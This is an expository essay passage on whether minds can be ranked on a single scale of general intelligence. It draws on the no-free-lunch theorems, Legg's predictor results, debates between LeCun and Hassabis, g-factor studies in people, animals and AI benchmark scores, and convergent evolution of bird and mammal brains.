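where both sums run over all possible problems *f*, and *d* is the list of values the algorithm has found after trying *m* different points. Any measure of performance that depends only on this list therefore has the same average for both algorithms. Repeat visits to a point don't count as tries, and neither does the time an algorithm spends thinking between tries.

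Suppose, for example, that three boxes in a row each may or may not contain a coin, which gives eight possible arrangements. Someone who opens the boxes from left to right finds the first coin on the first try in four arrangements, on the second in two and on the third in one, and finds no coin in the last arrangement. Opening them from right to left or in a random order gives the same numbers.

The theorem also applies to the baker who looks for a better cake by making small changes. Averaged over all possible landscapes, walking downhill is as good a way to find a peak as climbing uphill. Every combination of heights occurs equally often across these landscapes, so the baker can't use the heights she has already measured to predict the next one.

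But small steps are informative in only a tiny fraction of those landscapes. Ten points in a row, each with ten possible heights, give ten billion landscapes. Fewer than 200,000 of them never change by more than one unit of height between neighbouring points. Almost all the rest are jumbles, so the average mostly reflects jumbles. A spoonful more sugar usually makes a slightly different cake, so the baker's problem wasn't drawn uniformly from that set.

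This is the usual reply to the theorem, and it agrees with Wolpert and Macready, who wrote that an algorithm's average performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it actually meets. They gave this as the reason many search algorithms work well in practice. Legg and Hutter defended their own measure in the same way, since its weights are far from uniform.

The reply requires an assumption about the world that the theorem can't supply. The website *No Free Lunch Theorems* describes Wolpert's related result on learning as a formal version of Hume's argument that past experience can't by itself justify predictions about the future. People are confident that the world has regularities, and a mind that exploits them will beat one that guesses. But the theorem doesn't determine how many kinds of mind it takes to exploit them all. One learner may do well on most of the world's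 problems if they share a great deal of structure, but different learners may be best for different groups of problems if those groups have little in common.

Even on the uniform average, the theorem doesn't make all algorithms alike. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*, an earlier paper by Wolpert and Macready, loosely describes the result as a balance of wins, in which an algorithm that beats another on some problems loses to it on exactly as many. Strictly, the two algorithms have the same overall collection of scores, but not necessarily the same number of wins. If one algorithm scores 1, 2 and 3 on three problems and another scores 2, 3 and 1, their averages are equal, but the second wins twice. The 1997 paper discusses such head-to-head differences. Algorithms with equal averages can have very different strengths and weaknesses, which is roughly what Kelly would expect.

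### Powerful predictors have to be complex

The no-free-lunch theorem gives every problem the same weight, including problems with no pattern to learn. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, shows that even if we consider only problems with short descriptions, no single simple program can learn them all.

He considers programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and try to predict the next digit. A program *learns* a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however long this takes. For any predictor, we can construct a sequence it always gets wrong by making each digit the opposite of the one it predicts. Generating this sequence takes only the predictor and an instruction to reverse its answers, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor.

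Every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence. Legg concludes that a predictor able to learn every sequence with a complexity of up to *n* bits must have a complexity of at least *n* bits, apart from a constant that doesn't depend on *n*. He also shows that slightly more than *n* bits is enough. A short program can't make up the difference by studying the sequence for longer or by rewriting itself, since the rewritten program would still be a product of the short one and the sequence.

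A different program, no more complex, predicts the troublesome sequence perfectly by generating it. That program also has a sequence on which it always fails. So every computable predictor fails on some sequence that another predicts perfectly, and none is best at everything. Legg extends his results to agents that act for rewards, since choosing an action well requires predicting its consequences.

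Legg also proves that above some value of *n*, which he puts at around 1,000 bits (about one sentence of ordinary text) for reasonable choices, mathematicians working in a given formal system can't prove that any particular program learns every sequence up to that complexity. Such programs exist, and somebody might build one, but they couldn't prove how general it was. He infers that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly a matter of experiment.

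Another of Legg's results considerably weakens this argument against one elegant general mind. The sequences that require a complex predictor are practically impossible to compute. If some program can produce the *n*th digit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large enough *n*, then one fixed and simple predictor learns the sequence. Any sequence we are likely to meet in nature presumably falls in this class.

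The simple predictor is useless in practice, however. To predict digit 101, it runs every program of up to 100 bits for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, or about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps in total. An elegant general learner is therefore possible in principle for every sequence that matters, but it would take too long to run. Legg points out that his main argument still works when complexity includes running time, because reversing a digit takes almost no time. A predictor with limited computation will always fail on some sequence that takes only slightly more computation to produce. Real minds have limited computation, so they need shortcuts, and different shortcuts suit different problems.

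### Universal computers and universal minds

Some people use the theory of computation to argue for the opposite conclusion. A general-purpose computer can run any program, given enough time and memory, so all such computers can perform the same computations. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch extends this to minds, arguing that any mind that can create explanations can in principle explain anything that another mind can. People could then understand whatever a superintelligence understands, though perhaps more slowly and with the help of notes. The physicist Stephen Wolfram goes further in *A New Kind of Science* (2002). His principle of computational equivalence is that almost all processes that are not obviously simple are equally sophisticated as computations.

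Deutsch's view allows for a difference in kind between minds that can explain and minds that can't. Minds that can explain would differ from each other only in things like speed, memory and knowledge. This would answer Kelly's doubt about people, because humans could in principle understand everything about a greater mind. Wolfram's principle is less useful for comparing minds, because it applies to a turbulent liquid as much as to a brain. The equivalence it describes therefore has little to do with what makes a brain intelligent.

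Kelly's objection about limited time and memory applies here too. Suppose a computer carries out a billion steps in a second. A person following the same program with pencil and paper, at one step a second and without sleep, would need almost 32 years to do the same work. The two have the same repertoire, but only the computer is fast enough to use the program to play a game of chess. Memory can be an even stricter limit, because a system that runs out of it can't finish, however long it works.

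A system also has to acquire the program. A new computer may be capable of running a program that translates Finnish, but it can't translate Finnish until that program is installed. A mind's abilities depend on which programs it will find by learning, given the experience it is likely to have and the time available. Two universal systems could differ greatly in this respect. One might learn languages quickly and geometry slowly, and the other the reverse. They would have different profiles of strengths, so they could be of different types in practice even if they had the same repertoire in principle. Deutsch might answer that a universal explainer can work out what is slowing it down and correct it. That may be true of some limits, but it is a claim about how minds learn, and the universality of computers doesn't prove it.

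### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that there is no such thing as general intelligence and called the concept "complete BS". According to The Decoder, he objected that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, which he said isn't general. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

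According to Fast Company (2025), LeCun also pointed out, like Kelly, that machines and other animals beat people at some tasks. He said people seem general to themselves only because the problems they can think of are the ones they can grasp. This is doubtful, because people can describe problems they can't solve. Legg's reversed sequences are an example, since anyone, including a predictor's designer, can understand how to construct a sequence that defeats that predictor.

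Hassabis argued that the human brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, so it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Two months later, LeCun and three colleagues replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They consider it far from obvious that brains have this property even approximately. Even if brains do, they argue, people have finite time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

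The fraction of possible problems that a person could learn is certainly tiny. Suppose that a problem consists of giving the right yes-or-no answer to every possible pattern of 60 switches. Writing down the answers to one arbitrary problem of this kind takes more than a billion billion bits, and most of these problems have no shorter description. But nearly all of them are arbitrary lists with no rule behind them, like the jumbled landscapes, so no other practical mind could learn them either. Counting problems in this way gives them all equal weight, while Hassabis ignores the resources that learning takes. He may be right about a brain with unlimited resources, and LeCun about one with ordinary resources. If so, much of their disagreement is over which of these deserves the word "general".

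Goldfeder and colleagues also use the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that a truly general system is not feasible. In their version, a system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This argument is separate from the theorem and assumes that the system divides its energy equally. A system could instead give half its energy to the most important task, a quarter to the next, an eighth to the next and so on, so every task would get some. The later tasks would get very little, but whether this matters depends on how important they are and how much they share with the earlier ones.

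These arguments are more persuasive about the drawbacks of generality. Many planning problems are intractable in the worst case, so a system that must handle any of them has no efficient method, while one that handles a restricted set can exploit what those problems have in common. When one AI model learns several tasks, the tasks can also interfere with each other. The paper's example of successful specialisation is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and the paper argues that the same AI should not also fold laundry. It makes an exception for a general system that contains specialised parts and sends each task to the right one. With enough resources, such a system might match the specialists at everything, and whether to call it one mind or several would then be partly a matter of taste.

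Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing general intelligence with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*. A system has it if it can adapt to outperform people at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. The measure is how fast it learns new tasks. This seems close to what many people mean by general intelligence, because a system that can learn to fold either proteins or laundry is a general learner before it is a specialist. Somebody also has to decide how much weight each task gets, because one system may learn chemistry faster than another but music more slowly. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict the tasks to those that have utility, but leave the definition of utility to others.

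### How much the weights matter

Minds can therefore be ranked on a single scale, but only by choosing weights, whether from a reference machine, a count of problems or a judgment of usefulness. No theorem discussed here determines the right weights. This matters little for some purposes. If an employer needs someone to translate and keep the books, a candidate who is better than the others at both tasks ranks first under any positive weights. Such task lists don't include the environments that Leike and Hutter devised to punish a particular agent.

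When each candidate is better at something, the pattern of scores determines how much the choice of weights affects the ranking. P and Q were an extreme case, because each was good exactly where the other was bad, so the winner was whichever did better in the environment with more weight. If abilities mostly rise and fall together, as they would with a strong general factor, most reasonable weights will put minds in nearly the same order. A single scale would then summarize the differences between minds well, even with no mathematical reason to prefer one set of weights. If abilities vary independently, almost every change of weights will change the order, and a single number will leave out most of the differences.

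## What test scores show in people, animals and AI models

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who score well on one cognitive test tend to score well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He proposed that a single hidden variable, known as *g* or the *general factor*, influences all the scores. In *The evolution of general intelligence*, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) count the pattern among the most replicated findings in the study of individual differences. Researchers have since reported similar patterns in several animal species and in AI models, but what they can infer about minds from a general factor depends on how they calculate it.

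### Extracting a general factor

Suppose many people take four tests, and every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5. (A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means that one score predicts the other perfectly.) Rescale each test so that its scores have a variance of 1, where variance measures how spread out the scores are. The four tests then have a total variance of 4. Now look for the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from person to person. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise one could increase the variance just by using bigger weights. The tests are all alike in this example, so the best weights are equal, at ½ each. The variance of the sum is

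4 × (½)² + 12 × (½)² × 0.5 = 1 + 1.5 = 2.5

The first term comes from the four tests, and the second from the correlation of each test with the other three. This weighted sum is the *first principal component*, and 2.5 is its *eigenvalue*. The component accounts for 2.5/4, or 62.5%, of the variance. The other three components each have an eigenvalue of 0.5 and account for 12.5% of the variance.

With *k* tests that all correlate at *r*, the first component's share is [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]/*k*. Four unrelated tests would give it 25%, so a percentage means little without the number of tests. Many researchers therefore use *parallel analysis*, which keeps a component only if it is bigger than those from a table of random numbers of the same shape. A related method, *factor analysis*, models only the variance that the tests share. With that method, the general factor would account for 50% of the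 total variance in this example, so percentages from the two methods aren't quite comparable.

Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the first component typically explains 40 to 60% of the variance in human tests. Burkart and colleagues put it at around 40%. In a 1993 survey of more than 460 sets of test scores, John Carroll found a hierarchy with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge in the middle, and narrow skills at the bottom. *g* also predicts school results and job performance better than specific abilities do. When researchers extract *g* from two batteries made up of different tests, the two versions correlate at more than 0.95. So among people, the choice of weights matters much less than it might have.

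### Rival explanations

A single cause could produce the table of correlations in the example. If one general ability accounted for half the variance of every test, and the other half were specific to each test, every pair of tests would correlate at 0.5.

The same correlations could also arise without a general ability. Suppose that the mind has 100 small abilities that vary independently, and that each test draws on a random 50 of them. Any two tests will share about 25 abilities, so their scores will correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5. The first component again explains 62.5% of the variance. Godfrey Thomson proposed a theory of this kind in 1916. His theory and Spearman's predict the same correlations, so we can't use the correlations to decide between them.

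In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another rival, called *mutualism*, in which abilities start out independent in early childhood and then help each other develop. Reading well helps a child learn from an arithmetic textbook, for example, and being good with numbers helps her follow more of what she reads. By adulthood the scores correlate even though they never had a common source. According to *process overlap theory*, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, scores correlate because different tests require some of the same mental processes. Working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, is an obvious candidate, since its average correlation with *g* is 0.72.

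Krakauer distinguishes *psychometric g*, a statistical regularity that almost everyone accepts, from *psychological g*, a real capacity that would explain it. Only psychological *g* would contradict Kelly's remark that human intelligence is a society of intelligences. Mutualism describes something very like a society, in which abilities help one another improve. Psychometric *g* is still evidence against the idea that strength in one area brings weakness in another, because such trade-offs would produce negative correlations.

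The best-known alternative to *g* is the theory of multiple intelligences, which the psychologist Howard Gardner set out in *Frames of Mind* (1983). He listed seven: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical and bodily intelligence, and the understanding of other people and of oneself. He thought they were largely independent, partly because brain damage can destroy one and spare the rest, and because some people have a single extraordinary talent alongside severe disabilities. Psychometricians object that linguistic, mathematical and spatial scores correlate, which they wouldn't if the abilities were independent. Gardner replied that the usual tests all rely on language and logic, even when they are meant to measure something else. This may explain part of the correlation, but it doesn't provide scores that show the intelligences are largely independent.

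Gardner's evidence from brain damage is compatible with *g*. A car's engine can fail while its brakes still work, and vice versa, but cars with good engines also tend to have good brakes because expensive cars have better versions of both. Carroll's hierarchy also allows for separate abilities below *g*. Gardner's critics can therefore accept that there are several abilities while holding that a person's level in one helps predict their level in the others.

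A factor analysis can only detect differences between the individuals in it. Nearly everyone has two eyes, so the number of eyes explains almost none of the variation in people's eyesight, even though eyes are essential for seeing. Similarly, *g* won't reflect any organisation that all human minds share. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that *g* is a property of a population. It doesn't measure how general any one mind is.

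### Animals

Researchers look for *g* in an animal species by giving a group of its members a range of tasks. In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues tested 56 mice on five kinds of learning, including finding their way and avoiding something unpleasant, and a single factor explained 38% of the variance. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* lists reports of a *g* factor in mice, dogs, non-human primates and some birds, and gives about 40% as the typical share of variance explained. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) adds pigeons to the list.

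The figure of 40% is similar to the human one, but with fewer tasks it can come from much weaker correlations. By the formula above, if four tasks correlate at only 0.2, the first component explains 40% of the variance. With twelve tests, the correlations would have to be about 0.35. The mice's 38% on five tasks corresponds to an average correlation of little more than 0.2.

Many of the samples are also small. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, looked back at three earlier searches for a general factor. In the three searches, 8, 6 and 12 of the 15 correlations between tasks were below 0.25. Such studies typically have fewer than 20 animals. Even with 20, two unrelated tasks can easily show a correlation of 0.4 or −0.4 by chance.

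In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) pooled 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tasks. The average was 0.185, with a 95% interval from 0.087 to 0.287. At that level, an animal's score on one task accounts for about 3% of the variance in its score on another. Poirier and colleagues also argue that reducing many scores to a few components can produce spurious results if done incorrectly. In a case study, they instead modelled the separate traits together with data on how the animals were related, and found genetic links between abilities that the usual method would have hidden.

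This is fairly weak support for animal *g*, although the true correlations may be higher. An animal may do badly on a task because it is frightened or has just eaten, and such noise lowers every correlation. If half the variance in each task were noise, a true correlation of 0.37 would appear as 0.185. Larger samples wouldn't fix this, but testing each animal several times on each task would help.

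In 2017, Burkart and colleagues judged that the evidence from rodents and primates was consistent with general intelligence, in the sense of reasoning and flexible behaviour. They contrasted this with the view that an animal's mind is a collection of *modules*, each evolved to solve one problem, such as remembering where food is hidden. Their own model combines the two. Some specialised skills develop automatically, while an animal learns others and practises them until they become automatic. They accepted that a statistical factor doesn't necessarily represent general intelligence, and proposed tests it should pass before being interpreted that way.

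Several critics, in commentaries printed with the article, thought it still moved too easily from one to the other. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, argue that general intelligence is an abstraction from a pattern of scores and doesn't explain how the underlying processes evolved. Arden and Zietsch (2017) state their objection in their title, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. Buskell and Halina, in *Domains of generality*, find that the article uses "general intelligence" in several senses that aren't equivalent. Hauser (2017), in *Of mice and men, nature and nurture, and a few red herrings*, rejects the choice between modules and general intelligence, and denies that modules have to be inflexible.

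Thomson's 100 abilities show that the critics are right that correlations alone can't prove a general ability exists. Even if mice and people both have one, it may work differently in the two species. Animals' scores may depend more on simple learning by association, while people are more likely to look for a rule. Some recent studies interpret the correlations more carefully. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* reports a common factor in dogs but treats it as only a statistical construct until it passes further checks, such as whether it correlates with a tendency to explore.

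### Ranking species

Even a strong general factor (*g*) within every species wouldn't let us rank the species. If crows that are better at remembering places also tend to be better at following a pointing finger, and the same holds for dogs, then each species has a general factor. But if the average crow is better at remembering places and the average dog is better at following a finger, neither species is ahead overall.

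One species could beat another on every task even if, within each species, an individual's score on one task did not predict its score on the next. For this reason, Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, compared individual cotton-top tamarins, a small South American monkey, rather than different species. They found signs of a general factor, but it explained only a small part of the variance in each task.

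*A Modular Mind?*, a study of seven primate species, reports that Schmitt and colleagues gave long-tailed macaques and olive baboons the same tasks on physical and social understanding. The species differed in particular domains, in ways a general factor could not explain. Two species of monkey are a small sample, but this is the kind of result one would expect if species differed in type. Human *g* has no bearing on whether they do. Esther Herrmann and colleagues compared individuals within a species across 15 physical and social domains, and found that one factor wasn't enough to account for the chimpanzees' scores.

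### A common factor among AI models

Researchers look for a general factor in AI by treating each model as a test-taker and each *benchmark*, a standard set of problems with a scoring rule, as a test. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 language models on twelve tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and one factor explained about 66% of the variance. They preferred to call this factor achievement rather than intelligence, because it looked more like acquired knowledge than an ability to solve new problems. That year Yangjun Ruan and colleagues used the main components of benchmark scores to predict how models would do on other tasks. An earlier study of 29 models by Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors.

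The research organisation Epoch AI now combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. No model has taken all of them, so Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is by comparing the scores of models that have taken more than one. If the same models score 80% on one benchmark and 20% on another, the second is harder, and a good score on it counts for more. A single scale is a reasonable summary because a model's rank in one category, such as mathematics, is a fairly good guide to its rank in others. Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones.

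The largest components in recent studies account for most of the variance, except when the tests are about safety.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance on the main dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer, 2026 | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?* | 96 | 12 | 79% |
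| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) | 134 | 8 safety tests | 47% |

Zhu used a leaderboard from July 2026, and some of the 96 entries are the same model with different settings. Four of the twelve benchmarks were economic, meaning they imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and parallel analysis kept only one factor. The economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. A plain average of models' other scores accounted for 77% of the variance in their economic scores, and three factors raised this to 81%. The improvement disappeared when Zhu used a different family of prediction methods, so a single number may leave something out, but not much.

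### The second dimension

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, describes the variation in AI models' benchmark scores that remains after removing the main component, which captured about half the variance. Models high on the second component did well on *agentic* tasks, such as operating a computer through many steps, and badly on vision and advanced mathematics. The five models highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models. The component was only borderline significant, but it fits Anthropic's reputation for concentrating on agentic coding.

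Krakauer found a different second component that accounted for 7% of the variance. It separated simple arithmetic problems and short programming tasks from competition mathematics and difficult science questions. After removing the main component, he found that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He took this as evidence of specialisation masked by the general factor.

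Most of that average correlation comes from the method. The tests counted about equally towards the main component, so removing it was almost the same as subtracting each model's average score. What remains for each model adds up to about zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on others. With five equally variable tests, this alone makes the average correlation −0.25. The grouping of the tests is more informative, because the method doesn't require the two harder tests to stay positively correlated with each other. But the grouping is suggestive at best, since the sample had only 19 models.

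Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used far more data, covering over 4,000 openly available models and six benchmarks. They found a strong general factor plus smaller factors specific to particular benchmarks. After accounting for the general factor, models tuned to follow instructions scored much higher on the instruction-following test but lower on a test of loose, commonsense reasoning. This looks like one of the trade-offs that Kelly assumed, although the estimate for the reasoning test was much less reliable than the one for instruction-following.

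*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* finds that three factors are needed to describe models' scores on safety tests. Two of them, truthfulness and how readily a model refuses requests, have a correlation of only 0.01. The second dimension and the strength of the first therefore depend on which benchmarks researchers include. A set of tests chosen to measure ability will usually show a stronger general factor than one that also measures how a model behaves.

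### What the models have in common

Some of the correlation comes from progress over time. Among children aged four to fourteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Models released years apart also differ on almost any task, and Epoch AI acknowledges that this raises the correlations between benchmarks. Krakauer removed the trend by comparing each model's score with the score expected from its release date, and the main component's share fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data, the main factor's share of the variance common to the tests fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though with so few models the true drop could be zero or more than twice as large. In both cases, a strong general factor remains among models of the same age.

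Size is another common cause. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies is mostly a proxy for model size. After he adjusted for size, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Hardy and colleagues also found that their general factor rose steadily with the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model's network.

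Scale could be part of how general ability works rather than a distortion, just as a bigger engine makes a car faster. But a common factor could also arise without any general ability. Suppose every school in a country taught the same twelve subjects and the schools differed only in their budgets. Richer schools would get better results in all twelve, and one factor would explain most of the differences between schools, even though music and chemistry would still be separate abilities.

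Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, developers have to improve each ability separately, and they do so because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores look much the same in both. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as a little evidence for the contingent world, because a company's focus on coding agents didn't also make its models exceptional at mathematics. Developers' spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, although such training could also improve other abilities.

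The models are also much more alike than the test-takers in a human study need to be. Nearly all are *transformers*, the kind of neural network behind current language models, and they learned from overlapping collections of internet text. Their makers compete for the same customers and watch the same benchmarks. Many of the 4,000 models that Hardy and colleagues analysed are modified copies or mixtures of a few originals, so the sample contains far fewer than 4,000 independent cases.

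The table leaves out systems that are organised differently from language models, such as chess engines and protein-folding programs, because they can't attempt most of the benchmarks. If twelve specialists took twelve tests, and each scored 1 on its own test and 0 on the others, every pair of tests would have a correlation of −1/11, or about −0.09, and there would be no general factor. A table of language models shows how language models vary, but we can't use it to predict what would happen if it also contained minds with a different architecture or history, which are the minds that matter most for Kelly's claim of plurality. Finding out whether separately trained models come to resemble each other internally requires evidence other than scores.

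### Jagged abilities

Many people who use AI models describe the models' abilities as "jagged", meaning that a model does very well on one problem and fails on another that looks similar or easier. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives an example from a study by researchers at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and, on Sunday, twice as many as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the count, so he has 190 in total. All the models in the study did substantially worse when problems contained irrelevant details like this one. According to the essay, one skill can often predict similar skills in people, but not in AI.

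This is compatible with the factor studies, in which one score predicts another even better for AI models than for people. A factor analysis of AI models measures how they differ from each other, so it can't detect unevenness that they all share. Suppose three models score 90, 80 and 70 on algebra, and 30, 20 and 10 on reading a clock face. The two tests correlate perfectly, and a single factor explains all the differences between the models. But every model scores 60 points lower on reading clocks than on algebra, and a person might easily have the opposite profile. This shared profile is better evidence that AI models are a different type of mind from us than any difference among them.

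Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compared models with people more directly in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They took ten broad abilities from the modern version of Carroll's hierarchy and scored each out of 10, with a total of 100 representing a well-educated adult. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-4 got zero for four abilities: solving unfamiliar problems, seeing, hearing and storing new long-term memories. GPT-5 got zero only for memory storage, and it got the full 10 for mathematics. The totals depend on the choice to weight the abilities equally, but the separate scores don't. On most abilities GPT-5 was closer than GPT-4 to the level of a well-educated adult, but the difference between its best and worst scores was larger.

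Some gaps have closed since then. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was one of the tests that counted against a model on Epoch AI's Claude component. The best model solved about 5% of the problems when the set launched in July 2025. QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Zhu's July results also give little sign that models did well on exams at the expense of practical work, or the reverse.

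It is harder to say how far the whole profile has levelled out. Hendrycks and colleagues' scores stop at GPT-5, and Apple's kiwi problems are older than the models of 2026. A model can also score well on benchmarks and still be brittle. The Yale Review points out that the questions may have been in a model's training data, and that tests written for people are designed for test-takers who haven't memorised large parts of the internet. The choice of benchmarks isn't neutral either. Epoch AI suspects that tests on which the best models do badly attract the most attention. Developers then work on those tests, so old gaps close quickly, but this is little evidence about gaps that nobody has thought to test.

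How a gap closes also matters. A model's profile may level out because the model generalises, as when training on mathematics also makes it better at reading clocks. The profile can become just as level if developers have to find each weakness and collect data to fix it, but then people are supplying much of the generality. In late 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Testing this on a current model requires tasks unlike anything in its training data, and outsiders usually don't know what that data contains.

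## Minds and models that arose separately

Language models resemble each other partly because their makers train them in similar ways on similar text, so minds that arose separately are better evidence of how many workable designs exist. Biologists use the term *convergent evolution* for separate lineages evolving the same trait, as birds and bats did with wings, which their last common ancestor lacked. If separate lineages keep arriving at the same way of thinking, there may be few ways that work, but if they solve the same problem differently, there must be several.

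### What a repeated solution can show

Suppose walkers start at random places on a landscape in thick fog, and each climbs until no step leads upwards. If there are *N* hilltops, all equally easy to reach, two walkers end up on the same one with probability 1/*N*, so if they do meet, *N* is probably small. But some hills are much easier to reach than others. If one broad hill collects 90% of the walkers and a thousand narrow hills share the rest, two walkers still meet about 81% of the time. Convergence therefore shows where a search method tends to end up. A different method, such as deliberate design, might find the thousand other hills.

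If two lineages have settled on different designs, and no small change would improve either one, that proves there are at least two such designs. Divergence is therefore stronger evidence than convergence, since any number of lineages could settle on the same design without proving that it is the only one. However, two lineages whose designs differ now may still be improving toward the same design.

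Whether two solutions count as the same also depends on whether we compare behaviour, computation or machinery. Two shopkeepers who both give the right change behave the same way, but their computations differ if one counts up from the price and the other subtracts it from the banknote. If both subtract, but one uses paper and the other an abacus, the same computation runs on different machinery. In an animal, the machinery is its anatomy. Matching behaviour is therefore only part of the evidence that two minds are of the same type, because they must also share an organisation.

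### Apes, ravens and crows

Crows, ravens and jays belong to the corvid family. *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain* lists toolmaking, planning for future needs and causal reasoning among corvids' abilities, and puts the last common ancestor of birds and mammals at about 300 million years ago.

In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call tested planning in bonobos and orangutans. The apes had learned to use a particular tool to get food from an apparatus. They then had to choose a tool while they couldn't reach the apparatus, carry it to another room and bring it back later. They did this more often than chance would predict, even when they had to keep the tool overnight. In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath gave five ravens a similar problem. The ravens learned to open a box with a stone, and later chose from a tray of objects while the box was absent. They usually took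 the stone, and used it when the box returned 15 minutes or 17 hours later. They also saved a token they could exchange for food. Ravens don't use tools in the wild, so their success is unlikely to come from a specialised instinct for handling tools.

Toolmaking is harder to interpret. In 2002 Alex Weir and colleagues reported that Betty, a captive New Caledonian crow, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food. Some orangutans have since made wire hooks. But in 2016 Christian Rutz and colleagues found that wild-caught New Caledonian crows often bend the twigs they use as tools, so Betty may have been adapting a habit of her species rather than inventing a solution.

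In 2020, Simone Pika and colleagues made a broader comparison by giving eight hand-raised ravens a version of the tests that Esther Herrmann's group had used on apes. The ravens scored about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans on most physical and social tasks, but lower on spatial ones. The sample was small, and because the tests came from primate research, they could easily miss abilities that ravens have and apes lack.

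Similar scores don't show that ravens and apes plan in the same way, or that either imagines the future. In 2018 Johan Lind built a computer model that learns only by association, and it reproduced the main results of the planning studies in both groups. The stone may have become attractive in itself because it had often led to food. If apes and ravens both chose tools for this reason, the experiments reveal little about convergence, because learning by association is much older than either group and both could have inherited it.

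Recordings from neurons show the computation more directly. In 2015 Helen Ditz and Andreas Nieder recorded single neurons in crows that were judging the number of dots on a screen. Each number-sensitive neuron fired most for one number and less for the numbers on either side, and the tuning fitted a logarithmic scale, on which 2 and 4 are as far apart as 4 and 8. Neurons in monkeys show the same pattern. This is good evidence that crows and monkeys encode number in the same way, but judging number is a small part of what either animal does.

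### Bird and mammal brains

The *pallium* is the upper part of the forebrain in all vertebrates. In mammals much of it forms the neocortex, a sheet of six layers, while in birds most of it consists of clusters of neurons. *The Functioning of a Cortex without Layers* argues that since some birds match mammals in ability, the two kinds of brain must perform similar operations, though they are organised differently. The example of the shopkeepers shows that this doesn't necessarily follow, but similarities in the wiring give the argument some support. *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* points out that the pallium contains a map of the body in both groups, and that nerve fibres in the bird pallium mark out columns resembling those in the mammalian cortex. The wiring also differs in that the bird neurons that receive sensory signals connect directly to the striatum, a region involved in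 choosing movements, and get more feedback from other neurons in the circuit.

The resemblance has two possible explanations. The common ancestor may already have had the circuit's types of neuron, which mammals later arranged in layers and birds in clusters. Or the two lineages may have built similar circuits from different cells. Biologists try to determine which is right by comparing where the cells form in the embryo and which genes they use.

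Earlier comparisons favoured separate origins for many regions of the bird pallium and the mammalian neocortex. *Evolution of Pallial Areas and Networks Involved in Sociality* reports that the largest part of the bird pallium and the neocortex grow from different compartments of the embryo, and that a comparison of more than 5,000 genes found no common origin for most of the adult regions. But gene activity can mislead in either direction. *Neural progenitors, patterning and ecology in neocortical origins* describes the objection that two regions may look alike because each lineage separately recruited the same developmental programme. Neurons also switch some genes on when they are active, so what an animal was doing before the experiment can change the comparison. *Controlling for activity‐dependent genes and behavioral states is critical* addresses this problem.

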